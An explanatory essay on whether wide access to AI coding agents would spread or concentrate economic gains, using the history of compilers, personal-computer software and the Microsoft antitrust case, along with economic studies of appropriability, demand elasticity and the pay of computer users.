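# Whether wide access to powerful AI tools would spread or concentrate economic gains: the evidence from software and computing

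## What it means to share or concentrate the gains from a tool

Gains from a tool spread when they reach many people and firms, and concentrate when a few firms or owners take most of them. Who benefits from a tool that raises productivity depends on more than whether it is cheap and easy to obtain. A worker who uses it may earn more, or may only finish sooner. The employer may keep the saving as profit, or may have to pass it to customers to match rivals' price cuts. The company that sells the tool may charge enough to take a good part of the gain itself.

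Computing has been through this several times. Compilers, which translate instructions that people can read into the code a machine runs, made programming cheaper from the 1950s on. Personal-computer programs, open-source software and rented cloud computers each lowered some other cost. The newest tool in the line is the coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, tests and revises software over many steps. Anthropic, which sells the agent Claude Code, reported an average cost to business customers of $13 per developer per active day, a figure that appears in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). Developers who connect their own programs to an AI model pay by the token, a fragment of text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge them a flat price per token with no volume discount, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*

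In an example with invented figures, a bakery chain with four shops and a supermarket chain with a thousand pay the same rate for the same agent. Each wants a program to predict how much to stock, which would save ten cents of wasted food per customer visit. The program would be worth $10,000 a year to the bakery chain, which has 100,000 visits a year, and $50 million a year to the supermarket chain, which has 500 million. If the agent can write it for $2,000, the supermarket chain seems to gain 5,000 times as much from the same purchase.

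That comparison ignores what each firm could do before. Suppose programmers would have charged $50,000 for the job. The supermarket would readily have paid that years ago, so the agent saves it only $48,000. The bakery chain could never have justified the expense, and it now gains $8,000 in the first year. That is eight cents per visit for the bakery chain and about a hundredth of a cent for the supermarket. But the supermarket can now also commission hundreds of minor programs that each save a tiny fraction of a cent per visit and would never pay for themselves in four shops. If competing supermarkets do the same and cut their prices, shoppers get most of the money and neither chain is much richer.

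### Who can gain, and how to tell

| Who may gain | How the gain reaches them | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the tool | Less time or money per task | Cost per task |
| Final customers | Lower prices, better products | Consumer surplus: the value buyers get beyond what they pay |
| Workers | More jobs, higher pay | Employment, wages, and the labour share: the part of income that goes to workers |
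| New firms | Products they could not previously afford to make | Entry: the arrival of new firms or products |
| Established firms | Lower costs, larger sales | Profit, and industry concentration: the few largest firms' share of sales |
| Sellers of the tool | A price above the cost of supplying it | Profit |
| Owners of the machines it runs on | Payment for chips, buildings and power | Return on capital |

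Most people belong to more than one row. A programmer may use the agent at work, buy groceries from a firm that uses it, and own shares through a pension fund in the company that sells it.

Consumer surplus is the hardest of these to see because it doesn't appear on a receipt. The idea goes back to Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that buyers put different values on different uses of the same good. As Bessen (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, when stone gets cheaper, existing users save money and other people start paving roads with it. Similarly, a company might have three uses for a program, worth $100, $60 and $30 to it. At $50 a licence, it buys two and has a surplus of $60. At $20, it buys all three and the surplus rises to $130.

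The same gain can be widely shared when measured by prices but concentrated when measured by market shares. Suppose ten firms each sell a tenth of the invoicing software in some market, at a price of $100 that just covers their costs. One of them cuts its cost to $80 and its price to $95. Every buyer is $5 better off, but the cheaper firm takes most of the market and earns $15 on each sale, while the other nine shrink or close. If wages make up most of the cost, the labour share also falls, because more of each sale is now profit.

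A cost saving tends to lower prices when the whole industry gets it, but barely moves them when only one firm does, because that firm's rivals still help set the price. The American fracking boom is an example from outside computing. US oil production nearly doubled between 2005 and 2015, a ban on exports helped open an unprecedented gap between American and world crude prices, and some refiners' costs fell more than others'. Refiners and their customers shared the benefit unevenly, according to NBER's *Fracking, Oil Prices, and the Pass-Through of Input Costs*. On its face, a cheap coding agent is more like the industry-wide case, because every competitor can buy it.

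Controlled studies have found large improvements when people use generative AI on defined tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) accepts those results but argues that they don't show workers will receive the gains, because that depends on competition between firms and on workers' bargaining power. It also cites research linking heavier AI investment by US firms to greater industry concentration.

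### Equal access, unequal gain

"Everyone has access" can mean several things. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability covers whether a person or firm can get an agent at all, given the law, the market and local infrastructure, and whether they can afford it, understand it and use it in their own language. Quality includes the underlying model's ability to reason and plan, its speed and reliability, its behavioural tendencies, and its connections to outside systems such as databases and company software. Quantity is the number of agents a user can run.

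Agents differ most from earlier programming tools in that having more of them is useful. A programmer who already has a compiler gains nothing from a second copy, but a second agent can do another job or try another approach to the same one. A firm with a larger budget can therefore buy more finished work at the same price per token. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a distributed workforce. In research they review, however, very similar agents produce overlapping work, and the benefit of adding more may fall sharply, while groups of varied agents do better.

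Two firms with the same access to a tool could still gain very different amounts from it. A firm needs people who know which program is worth having, can fit it into the way the business runs, and notice when it is wrong. Sharp and colleagues call these complementary factors, and argue that equal formal access can produce quite unequal benefits because people and firms hold such skills and knowledge unevenly. Giving the model away does not remove the problem. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users no longer depend on the seller for the model itself, but a shortage of engineers and of compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that AI models need, still holds them back.

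*Agentic Inequality* leaves open whether AI agents would spread or concentrate gains overall. Large firms could use private data to build better agents, win more users with them, and collect still more data. Cheap and capable agents could also let a start-up run operations that once required a large staff. The paper does not estimate the size of either effect, and most of the labour-market evidence it cites predates autonomous agents. The three dimensions are useful mainly as a checklist before treating a low price as proof that gains are shared.

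### Why income moves to what is still scarce

If every supermarket chain in the earlier example uses the agent equally well, none can charge extra for having it. A chain that tried to keep the whole ten cents would lose shoppers to one that kept only two. When all sellers have a tool, income moves towards the things they still need and cannot easily get, such as a good site, a trusted brand or years of customer records. These are complements, meaning that they become more valuable when the tool gets cheaper. Their owners may then receive a rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a worker, firm or machine in its present use.

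The standard account comes from the business economist David Teece (1986). In *Profiting from technological innovation*, he explained why innovators so often earn little from inventions that enrich their customers and imitators: where imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets. A later revision, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, separates innovations that are nearly impossible to protect, such as the simplex algorithm (a published method for solving planning problems), from those that are easy to protect, such as the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. It also separates generic assets from specialised ones. Many factories can make running shoes, so the owner of one has little power over a shoe designer. A distribution channel or service network that suits one kind of product is much harder to replace. If one firm had a complete monopoly over such an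 asset, and anyone could copy the innovation, Teece reckons the asset's owner could conceivably take all the profit.

His main example is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body. EMI, a British music and electronics company, invented it, and EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals that bought it needed training and servicing, which EMI was not equipped to provide and was slow to recognise as important. General Electric and Technicare already marketed medical equipment and had reputations for service. They could also take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and left the scanner business within eight years of the American launch.

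Software fits the pattern well. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, observes that digital businesses often have little protection against copying. Techniques such as deep learning (the training of layered neural networks on examples) are often available as open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share under its licence. This makes whatever must go with them more valuable, in this case large amounts of good data and a distinctive product. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, apply the argument to coding agents and suggest that a vendor may survive on its distribution and service even if customers can rebuild its program. Teece was writing about inventors, and users of a common tool are a slightly different case, but his argument seems to extend to them. A program that any competitor can reproduce in a week with an agent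 has about as little protection against copying as the simplex algorithm.

Knowing that a tool's complements gain value does not tell us who benefits. Land, energy connections, human attention and specialised compute may all stay scarce while software becomes almost free. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) points out that a model cannot assign the rents until it specifies who owns these things. It matters just as much which of them becomes the bottleneck, the stage of production that limits total output when the others speed up.

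A complement can also be a person. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI can replace some workers and complements others. If the replaceable workers' wage is held fixed across cases, the complementary workers do best when sellers of AI compete, less well when the seller is a monopolist and the government taxes part of its profit, and worst when the monopolist is unrestrained. A skilled programmer's gain from a coding agent therefore depends partly on how many companies sell coding agents.

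*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a more pessimistic model in which AI narrows skill differences between workers, value shifts to complementary assets that few firms own, and those firms reinvest their profits and pull further ahead. This result depends on the assumption, which the paper does not test, that better AI raises the return to those assets. If open-source AI let firms use the technology without much capital, the effect would weaken and might reverse.

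### How much an innovator keeps

William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, put a number on the innovator's part. He starts from a competitive industry in which every firm makes a product by the same method, at a cost of C0 per unit, and the price equals that cost. An innovator then finds a way to make it for C1. The new price is

P1 = C1 + a(C0 − C1)

where a is appropriability, the fraction of the cost saving that the innovator keeps as profit instead of passing on in lower prices. If nobody could copy the method, a would be close to 1, and the innovator would go on charging roughly the old price. If everybody could copy it at once, a would be zero and the price would drop all the way to C1.

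If the old cost is 100, the new cost is 90 and a, the innovator's share of the saving, is 0.07, the price becomes 90.70. Out of a saving of 10, the innovator keeps 0.70 and buyers get 9.30. The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method and better products arrive. Nordhaus represents this by multiplying a by e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate of decay and t is the years since the innovation. With decay of 20 percent a year, the innovator keeps about 0.57 after one year. After five years the innovator keeps about 0.26 and buyers get 9.74, still out of a total saving of 10.

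Nordhaus estimated a from the link between productivity and profit. If innovators keep much of what they create, profit margins should be higher when productivity is growing fast. He compared the margin (the income of capital owners divided by total costs) in the US nonfarm business sector from 1948 to 2001 with growth in multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. He ran the comparison eight ways, including with yearly and ten-year data, and got values of a between about 6 and 10 percent, with 7 percent as his central figure. Combining that figure with decay of 20 percent a year, economic growth of 3 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, he concluded that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the present value of the gains to society. Across all his variants, the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

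The decay rate is the weakest part of Nordhaus's estimate. He could not estimate both it and the first-year share, a, from his data, so he took a rate of 20 percent a year from research on how long firms keep renewing their patents. In one version of the calculation, a is 3.9 percent if profits decay at 10 percent a year and 15.7 percent if they decay at 40 percent. The overall share varies less, because a higher first-year share goes with faster decay. He also tried tracking margins from year to year, but got negative decay rates and dropped the attempt.

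Even if accurate, the 2.2 percent estimate measures something narrower than who gains from a tool. It is an average over very different industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains that drug makers with strong patents may keep a large part of the value they create, while producers of public-domain knowledge, such as better weather forecasting, earn nothing extra from it. Profit that moves from one American firm to another also cancels out in a sector-wide margin, so an industry could become far more concentrated without changing the estimate. Innovations that cross borders in either direction distort the estimate further, by an amount Nordhaus could not determine. The model also treats buyers as a single group, without separating rich customers from poor ones.

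Nordhaus counts only profit above the normal, risk-adjusted return on an investment, a choice that matters most for the owners of machines. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres and earns a normal 10 percent return receives $10 billion a year, but Nordhaus would count its innovational profit as zero. If a new tool needs a lot of expensive equipment, the owners of capital can therefore receive a larger share of national income while appropriability stays low.

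The estimate undercuts the assumption that a technology of huge social value must bring huge profits to its makers. Nordhaus applied the estimate to the stock boom of the late 1990s. The value of internet and computer companies rose by close to $5.8 trillion, which would have made sense if their founders could keep 90 percent of the gains. If they could keep only 7 percent, the rise should have been about $410 billion.

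### When cheaper software means more jobs

Whether workers gain depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price drops by one percent. Suppose a new tool halves the labour needed for each program and, because firms compete, halves the price too. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy four times as many programs (2 to the power of 2). Each takes half the labour, so the number of jobs doubles. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy twice as many programs and the number of jobs stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only about 1.41 times as many (2 to the power of 0.5), and the number of jobs falls by about 29 percent.

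Bessen, an economist at Boston University, used this reasoning to explain why productivity gains in manufacturing at first came with job growth and later with heavy job losses. American cotton mills raised output per worker nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century and kept hiring, because people bought a hundred times as much cloth. By his rough estimates, the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Dupuit's point about different uses explains the decline. While a good is expensive, people forgo many worthwhile uses of it, so a price cut brings in many new buyers. Once people own enough shirts, cheaper cloth hardly changes what they buy.

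Where software sits on that path is unsettled. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that there is room for expansion because cheaper development makes many more applications worth building, but it treats the size of the response as an open empirical question. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the world probably doesn't have much unmet demand for legal memos and consulting decks. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary short-run elasticity estimate of just above 1 for purchases of AI models. Demand for the software that people write with those models could behave differently.

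Hiring figures also leave open whether a tool's gains are shared or concentrated. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied the effect of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests and explains code, using data on 5,414 multinational firms. They found that among firms led to adopt Copilot by a scheduled contract review, adoption cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29 percent after a year. Total technical headcount did not change. Their estimate is the net effect of established companies writing more software and needing less labour for each piece. It leaves out any programmers smaller firms hired instead.

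Bessen's arithmetic also assumes that people still do part of the work. Most of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census still existed in some form in 2010. Some had disappeared because demand fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Automation was common in those sixty years, but most of it was partial. Bessen notes that if AI completely replaced the people in an occupation, demand for the product would no longer affect employment there, however elastic it was.

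## Compilers and high-level languages

A compiler takes over one part of a programmer's job and leaves the rest, the kind of partial automation that Bessen found in most occupations. The programmer writes in a high-level language, which uses formulas and words instead of the machine's own instructions, and the compiler translates. This line works out someone's pay in FORTRAN, a language that IBM released in 1957:

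`PAY = HOURS * RATE + BONUS`

The star means multiplication. On the IBM 704, the large scientific computer for which IBM wrote the first FORTRAN compiler, the line replaces four instructions:

| Instruction | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| LDQ HOURS | Copies the hours into a register, a small store inside the processor |
| FMP RATE | Multiplies them by the rate |
| FAD BONUS | Adds the bonus |
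| STO PAY | Puts the result in memory |

Programming by hand was harder than this suggests, because the 704 identified storage cells by number, not name, and somebody had to keep track of which value was in which cell. A good compiler could also avoid repeating calculations within a formula. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) gives a one-line program for solving a quadratic equation. B/2 appears twice in the program, but the compiler produced instructions that calculated it only once.

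### "Automatic programming"

In the early 1950s, programming mostly meant writing out machine instructions, so people called any system that took over some of that work "automatic programming". John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, recalls in his conference paper *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that some programmers in 1954 took the phrase to mean only that they could write short names for operations and storage cells, while others took it to mean fetching ready-made routines from a library.

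Most of these systems made the computer run five or ten times slower. Some promoters claimed that the systems understood what users wanted almost as well as a person would, but programmers who looked closely found only clumsy aids for clerical work. By 1954 most programmers believed that no machine could write efficient code.

Machine time was so expensive that Backus feared customers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. His group therefore spent most of its time making the compiler's output efficient, and more or less made up the language as it went along.

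### What FORTRAN cost and saved

Backus justified the project by the cost of programming. At a typical computer centre in 1954, programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging, the search for mistakes, took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent $50 an hour on programmers and $50 on the computer, and debugging took up half the computer's time, writing and fixing programs would account for $75 of every $100. That share would rise as computers got cheaper.

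Backus proposed FORTRAN to his boss, Cuthbert Hurd, in late 1953. IBM paid for the project for years without asking for a formal budget. This helped, because for two years the group kept estimating that it needed another six months. In an early report, the group said FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later read that line to an audience as evidence of the group's optimism, in *Transcript of Presentation*. The 1957 paper describes a more modest aim, to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been.

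The compiler took about 18 person-years to build and contained roughly 25,000 instructions. IBM bore nearly all of the cost, but United Aircraft, a customer, lent the project one of its best programmers, Roy Nutt, and North American Aviation let the group use its 704 at night for the final debugging.

In one early job described in the 1957 paper, a programmer took a one-day course, wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and got about 1,000 machine instructions after six minutes of compiling. The programmer thought coding it by hand might have taken three days. Backus and colleagues warned that an example chosen by a system's makers is a poor measure of its usefulness, and this one was well above average. Backus wrote in *Automatic Programming* (1958) that a statement typically produced seven instructions, not counting library routines.

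The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful cost records, found that a working instruction cost about a quarter as much to produce with FORTRAN as by hand. Programming and debugging usually made up between half and three quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so this saving would cut the total cost by roughly 38 to 56 percent. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 machines equipped to use it.

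Some of the gain came from programs that nobody would otherwise have written. Backus mentions a program to prove geometry theorems that he expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people writing programs like this felt the task would be virtually impossible if they also had to deal with the details of machine code.

### COBOL and the managers

FORTRAN was for scientists and engineers. In 1959 a committee of computer makers and government users, with the backing of the US Defense Department, began to design a common language for business. They called it COBOL, and its statements read like stiff English:

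`MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY`

People hoped that high-level languages would let managers read programs, and perhaps even write them. A single line of such a program can be easy to follow, but a payroll program also has to handle overtime, unpaid leave and typing errors, such as 400 hours entered instead of 40, and someone has to specify what it should do in each case.

COBOL did not remove the need for programmers. In the early 1970s, more than a decade after the language appeared, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics interviewed seven computer manufacturers and visited 136 places that used computers. The resulting report, *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), describes languages simple enough for non-specialists as being in early research, and says they might one day allow people to bypass programmers. At some small sites a manager did write the programs,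 but this was the manager of the data-processing department.

### Who was paid for compilers

Customers commonly rented IBM mainframes in the 1960s and 1970s (Monash Research, 2013), and IBM at first included the software. Customers therefore got FORTRAN at no extra charge, but only if they paid for a computer. Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* explains that free programs gave customers a reason to choose IBM and helped them put the machine to use. In the terms of the previous section, IBM gave away the tool and charged for its complement. Nobody can say how much of the rent was payment for the compiler.

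The IBM 704's main customers, aerospace companies, got the first savings. How much they passed on to aircraft buyers is unknown. IBM's rivals also gained, because the idea was easy to copy. IBM published the compiler's methods and sent every 704 site a complete listing of its code, and other manufacturers were soon offering very similar languages.

By the mid-1960s, independent software companies had products to sell to mainframe users, but manufacturers undercut them by bundling free programs with their machines. Rivals complained, the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit, and in 1969 IBM "unbundled", pricing many programs and services separately from its machines. History of Information's *Unbundling at IBM Gives Rise to the Software and Services Industry*, which dates the change to 1968, lists new charges for most systems engineering, training courses and future programs. IBM did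 not start charging for compilers that customers already had.

Burton Grad, who served on IBM's unbundling task force, writes in *A personal recollection* (2002) that many people see the decision as pivotal for business software, though he calls it one pivotal event among others. Unbundling clearly did not create the independent software firms, which were already selling, but it stopped IBM, their competitor, from offering new programs at no visible charge. IBM might have filled the new market itself, but Grad's oral history for the Computer History Museum (2007) describes IBM's failure to produce any successful application programs for large customers.

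The effect of a separate price is easier to see in training. Critchlow and colleagues found that once manufacturers charged for courses, many customers looked for alternatives, including private schools, colleges and classes they ran themselves. Customers now had a reason to compare providers, though some private schools had poor teachers and obsolete machines.

Compilers became cheap with the personal computer. In 1983 Borland, a small software company, released Turbo Pascal, a combined compiler and text editor, for $49.95, when competing products often cost several hundred dollars. In 1987 the programmer Richard Stallman released GCC, a compiler that anyone could use and copy at no charge, as part of a free-software project.

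These price cuts probably mattered most to people outside large organisations. In the Bureau's survey, a "small" computer site was one that paid up to $5,000 a month in rent. The price of a compiler mattered little to a firm paying that much, and even a free compiler was useless to someone without a computer. A $50 compiler opened programming to large numbers of hobbyists and tiny firms only once personal computers sold in large numbers. Annual sales rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to over 6 million in 1984.

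### Programmers' jobs and pay

Demand for programmers grew in the decades after FORTRAN, even as programs became cheaper to make. By the Bureau's count, the number of people in computer jobs of all kinds more than quadrupled during the 1960s, to 765,000 in 1970. Of these, 176,500 were programmers. The largest group was the 300,000 keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards.

The longest consistent series comes from *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016), a US Census Bureau report that converts data from earlier censuses to the 2010 job categories. The series leaves out groups such as keypunch operators but includes support staff and managers as well as programmers.

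| Year | US information technology workers | Share of labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% |

Counts of programmers alone are much less reliable because the official categories changed several times. Someone counted as a "programmer" in one decade could be a "software developer" in the next. The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, a post by a historian of computing, suggests that these changes explain at least part of an apparent fall in programmer numbers after 2000. In 2014, software developers made up 25 percent of employed IT workers and programmers 9.9 percent, or about 1.5 million people together. That is more than eight times the number of programmers counted in 1970, though the two groups do not match exactly.

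Pay rose much less than employment. In 2014 dollars, the median pay of men working full time in non-managerial IT jobs rose 9 percent, from $74,180 in 1970 to $80,895 in 2014. The median pay of women in these jobs rose 23 percent, from $57,315 to $70,385. Men's median pay across all occupations fell over the same period, so the amount by which men in IT out-earned other men grew from a third to about two thirds. Women in IT earned about 80 percent more than women in general in both years.

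Those figures suggest that programmers as a group did not keep most of the gains from better tools. An hour of programming yielded far more in 2014 than in 1970, but the median man's pay was only 9 percent higher. The rest presumably went to employers and to the people who used the software. The comparison is rough because the mix of jobs changed. By 2014 the figures included many computer support specialists, whose median pay was $52,550, while software developers earned $90,000 or more.

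### Did compilers create the jobs?

Employment grew after programming became cheaper, but computers were also becoming cheaper, and that alone would have created work for programmers. Suppose a computing job costs $100, half for programmers and half for the machine, and a compiler cuts the programmers' part by three quarters. The job now costs $62.50 and needs a quarter of the labour, so customers must order four times as many jobs to keep the same number of programmers employed. That would require a price elasticity of demand of almost 3.

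If the machine's price also halves, the cost drops to $37.50, and an elasticity of about 1.4 is enough. If the machine gets cheaper but there is no compiler, each job needs as many programmers as before, so any increase in orders means more work for them. A boom in programming jobs could therefore occur whether the compiler created jobs or destroyed some of those that cheap hardware was creating.

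The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaned towards the second view. In 1974 it expected new uses for computers to keep demand for programmers growing, though easier languages and ready-made programs would slow that growth. It forecast 250,000 programmers by 1980, a rise of 42 percent. It also found that computer jobs were spread across industries and states much as computers were. This fits the idea that hardware drove hiring, but cheap programming was also one reason to get a computer.

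We can't isolate the effect of compilers with these figures. Doing that would require comparing similar firms or countries that had the same computers but different access to compilers, and FORTRAN reached almost every 704 site at once. The employment counts also don't record how many programs people wrote or what they paid for them, so we can't estimate the elasticity of demand for programs. And they leave out the engineers and scientists who began to write their own programs, which was one of FORTRAN's original aims. The record rules out the prediction that a fourfold cut in the cost of programming must shrink the occupation, but it doesn't establish that the cut made the occupation grow.

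### A tool that runs on the user's own machine

Once someone has a compiler, using it again costs almost nothing. This was less true in 1957, when compiling a short FORTRAN program could occupy a very expensive machine for several minutes. Long compiling times were also the most obvious defect of the next version, FORTRAN II. On a personal computer, compiling came to take only a few seconds and a little electricity. A programmer with a copy of GCC can run it a thousand times a day without being charged, and no supplier can raise the price of that copy or take it away. Buyers of Turbo Pascal paid Borland once, whereas developers who buy AI by the token keep paying the seller for as long as they use it.

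A compiler also leaves a person to decide what to build, since it will translate a program even if the program is useless. When the output in IBM's 47-statement example was wrong, the programmer had to study the results, find the faulty statement and rewrite it. Critchlow and colleagues blamed many of the failed computer projects of the time on poor systems analysis, the work of finding out what an organisation needs and designing a system to provide it. They expected the number of systems analysts to grow by 61 percent during the 1970s, one and a half times as fast as the number of programmers.

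## Personal-computer programs and app stores

Personal computers and cheap compilers let two or three people write a program and sell it to the public. Most of these programs, from the boxed disks of the 1980s to phone apps, have earned little, and a few have earned a great deal.

One reason is that nearly all the cost of a program goes into the first copy. This fixed cost is the same however many people buy, while the marginal cost, that of each further copy, is close to nothing. Suppose two rival programs each cost $5 million to write, plus $2 a copy for a disk and manual. The one with a million buyers costs an average of $7 a copy, and the one with 20,000 buyers costs $252. The seller of the popular program can charge a price at which its rival would lose money and still fund a better version next year.

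Software also has network effects, meaning that a product gains value as more people use it. An accountant who uses the same spreadsheet program as everyone else can open clients' files and hire staff who already know the commands. A rival program has to be good enough to make up for the loss of these advantages.

### From VisiCalc to Excel

VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, came out in 1979 for the Apple II, an early personal computer. Dan Bricklin, who had the idea as a business student, wrote it with Bob Frankston. A spreadsheet is a grid of cells that can each hold a number or a formula that refers to other cells. If B1 holds the number of loaves a bakery sells and B2 holds the price, B3 can hold the formula B1*B2, which calculates the revenue. When the owner changes the price, the program recalculates the revenue and everything that depends on it. On paper, an owner whose yearly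 plan had ten such lines for each month had to correct 120 figures by hand.

According to eWeek, spreadsheets gave ordinary office workers fairly sophisticated financial modelling. Few of them could have afforded this kind of analysis before. eWeek also reports that spreadsheets and email did the most to justify companies' purchases of personal computers in the 1980s.

The inventors did less well. Their firm, Software Arts, gave a publisher exclusive worldwide rights to the program in exchange for an advance and a royalty of 35.7 percent of sales, according to *VisiCorp History*. The publisher kept about $64 of every $100 in sales, but it had to advertise the program and get it into shops.

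IBM's personal computer, released in 1981, gave VisiCalc's rivals an opening. VisiCalc's owners were slow to respond to the new machine, and from September 1983 a legal fight between its developer, Software Arts, and its publisher distracted them, according to *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*. Mitch Kapor's new company, Lotus, sold $53 million of its spreadsheet, 1-2-3, in the first year and $156 million in the second, according to The Wall Street Journal (2019). Software Arts' revenue fell by almost 75 percent in a year, to $3 million in 1984. Bricklin sold what was left of the firm to Lotus, which dropped VisiCalc. The program had sold about a million copies over six years, according to EBSCO.

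Lotus then lost its own lead when the operating system changed. Microsoft released Excel for Apple's Macintosh in 1985 and for Windows in late 1987, but Lotus didn't have a Windows version of 1-2-3 until 1991. By then reviewers were rating Excel the best spreadsheet, and it later took over the market.

Owning Windows probably helped Microsoft sell Excel, since it knew better than anyone how Windows would change, and it later sold Excel in a bundle with its word processor. But Excel had already become the leading spreadsheet on the Macintosh, where Apple owned the operating system, so the program's quality must explain a good part of its success.

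### How profit moved to the operating system

Network effects did not protect VisiCalc or 1-2-3 when customers moved to a new kind of machine. Microsoft's position was safer because almost every IBM-compatible computer came with its operating system, the program that runs the machine and that other programs depend on. Computer makers paid Microsoft for a licence, so it could earn money whether a customer wanted 1-2-3 or Excel. In Teece's terms, Microsoft owned the complement to every program that other companies wrote.

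IBM bought Lotus in 1995 for about $3.5 billion. Microsoft's market value was around $600 billion at the end of 1999, at the height of a stock market boom. That value also reflected profits from Excel and Word.

Other companies could write an operating system, but it was hard to get people to use it. Suppose a program costs $2 million to write and one computer owner in fifty will buy it for $20. On a system with 50 million users, the program brings in $20 million. On a new system with a million users, it brings in $400,000, so nobody writes it for that system. Customers then avoid the new system because it has few programs.

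This is the "applications barrier to entry", which became central to *United States v. Microsoft*, the antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states began in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers, and would have well over 80 percent even with the Macintosh included (Scoop, *Microsoft Court Ruling*). He also found that the barrier would keep customers from leaving even if Microsoft charged well above the competitive price for a significant period (U.S. Department of Justice, *The Applications Barrier to Entry*, 2006).

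Jackson put the number of Windows programs at 70,000 and thought a newcomer could not afford to create that many. The Cato Institute published a critique of this argument. Most people use only a handful of programs, but they don't all use the same ones, so a rival would need many more than any one person uses. A dentist, for example, may need the same word processor as everyone else and one program that only dentists buy.

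The case was mostly about web browsers. A browser can run the same application on any operating system, which would have weakened the barrier. Jackson found that Microsoft had acted illegally to hold back Netscape's browser. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding of monopoly but threw out his order to break up the company. Much business software later moved to the web, where the customer's operating system matters far less.

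### Bookkeepers and accountants

NPR's *Planet Money* estimated in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants. Bookkeeping clerks spent much of their time on calculations that a spreadsheet does instantly. Accountants spent more of their time deciding what to calculate and explaining the results, and clients seem to have asked questions like "what if we raise the price?" more often once the answers cost less.

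This fits Bessen's argument about elastic demand, but it is weak evidence about spreadsheets alone. Companies were also buying payroll and accounting packages, and they would have needed more accountants in a growing economy anyway. Most of the 600,000 accountants were also not the clerks who had lost their jobs, so the people the tool replaced could be worse off even if the total number of jobs rose.

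### Did computers raise their users' pay?

Economists have argued for decades about whether office workers shared in the gains from computers. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, a working paper that became an influential 1993 article, used the Current Population Survey, a large survey of US households. In October 1984 and October 1989 it asked people whether they used a computer at work. The proportion who did rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent. Krueger compared the pay of about 13,000 workers in each year with this equation:

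ln W = Xβ + αC + ε

W is the hourly wage and X stands for characteristics such as schooling and experience, whose effects are β. C is 1 for someone who uses a computer at work and 0 for someone who doesn't, and ε is everything the survey missed. The pay premium for computer users is e^α − 1. In 1989 it depended heavily on what Krueger held constant:

| Held constant | Premium in 1989 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% |
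| Schooling, experience, sex, race, union membership and similar | 20.6% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 17.6% |
| The same, but with 44 narrower occupations | 13.9% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 11.4% |

The wage premium for computer use falls as the workers being compared become more similar, so the estimate may still leave out an important difference between them. If employers gave computers to their ablest workers first, those workers would have earned more even without computers.

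Krueger tried several ways to rule this out. People who used a computer only at work earned about 18 percent more than people who used none, while those who used one only at home earned about 7 percent more. Among secretaries, who do fairly similar work, the premium was 6 percent in 1984 and 9 percent in 1989. He also had temporary-employment agencies surveyed in four cities, and they put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without. For bookkeepers, the estimated premium was about 9 percent, but the standard error was 6 points, so the true premium could easily have been zero.

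Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay by 10 to 15 percent. Since graduates were much more likely to use one, he estimated that the spread of computers explained a third to a half of the rise in the return to education during the 1980s.

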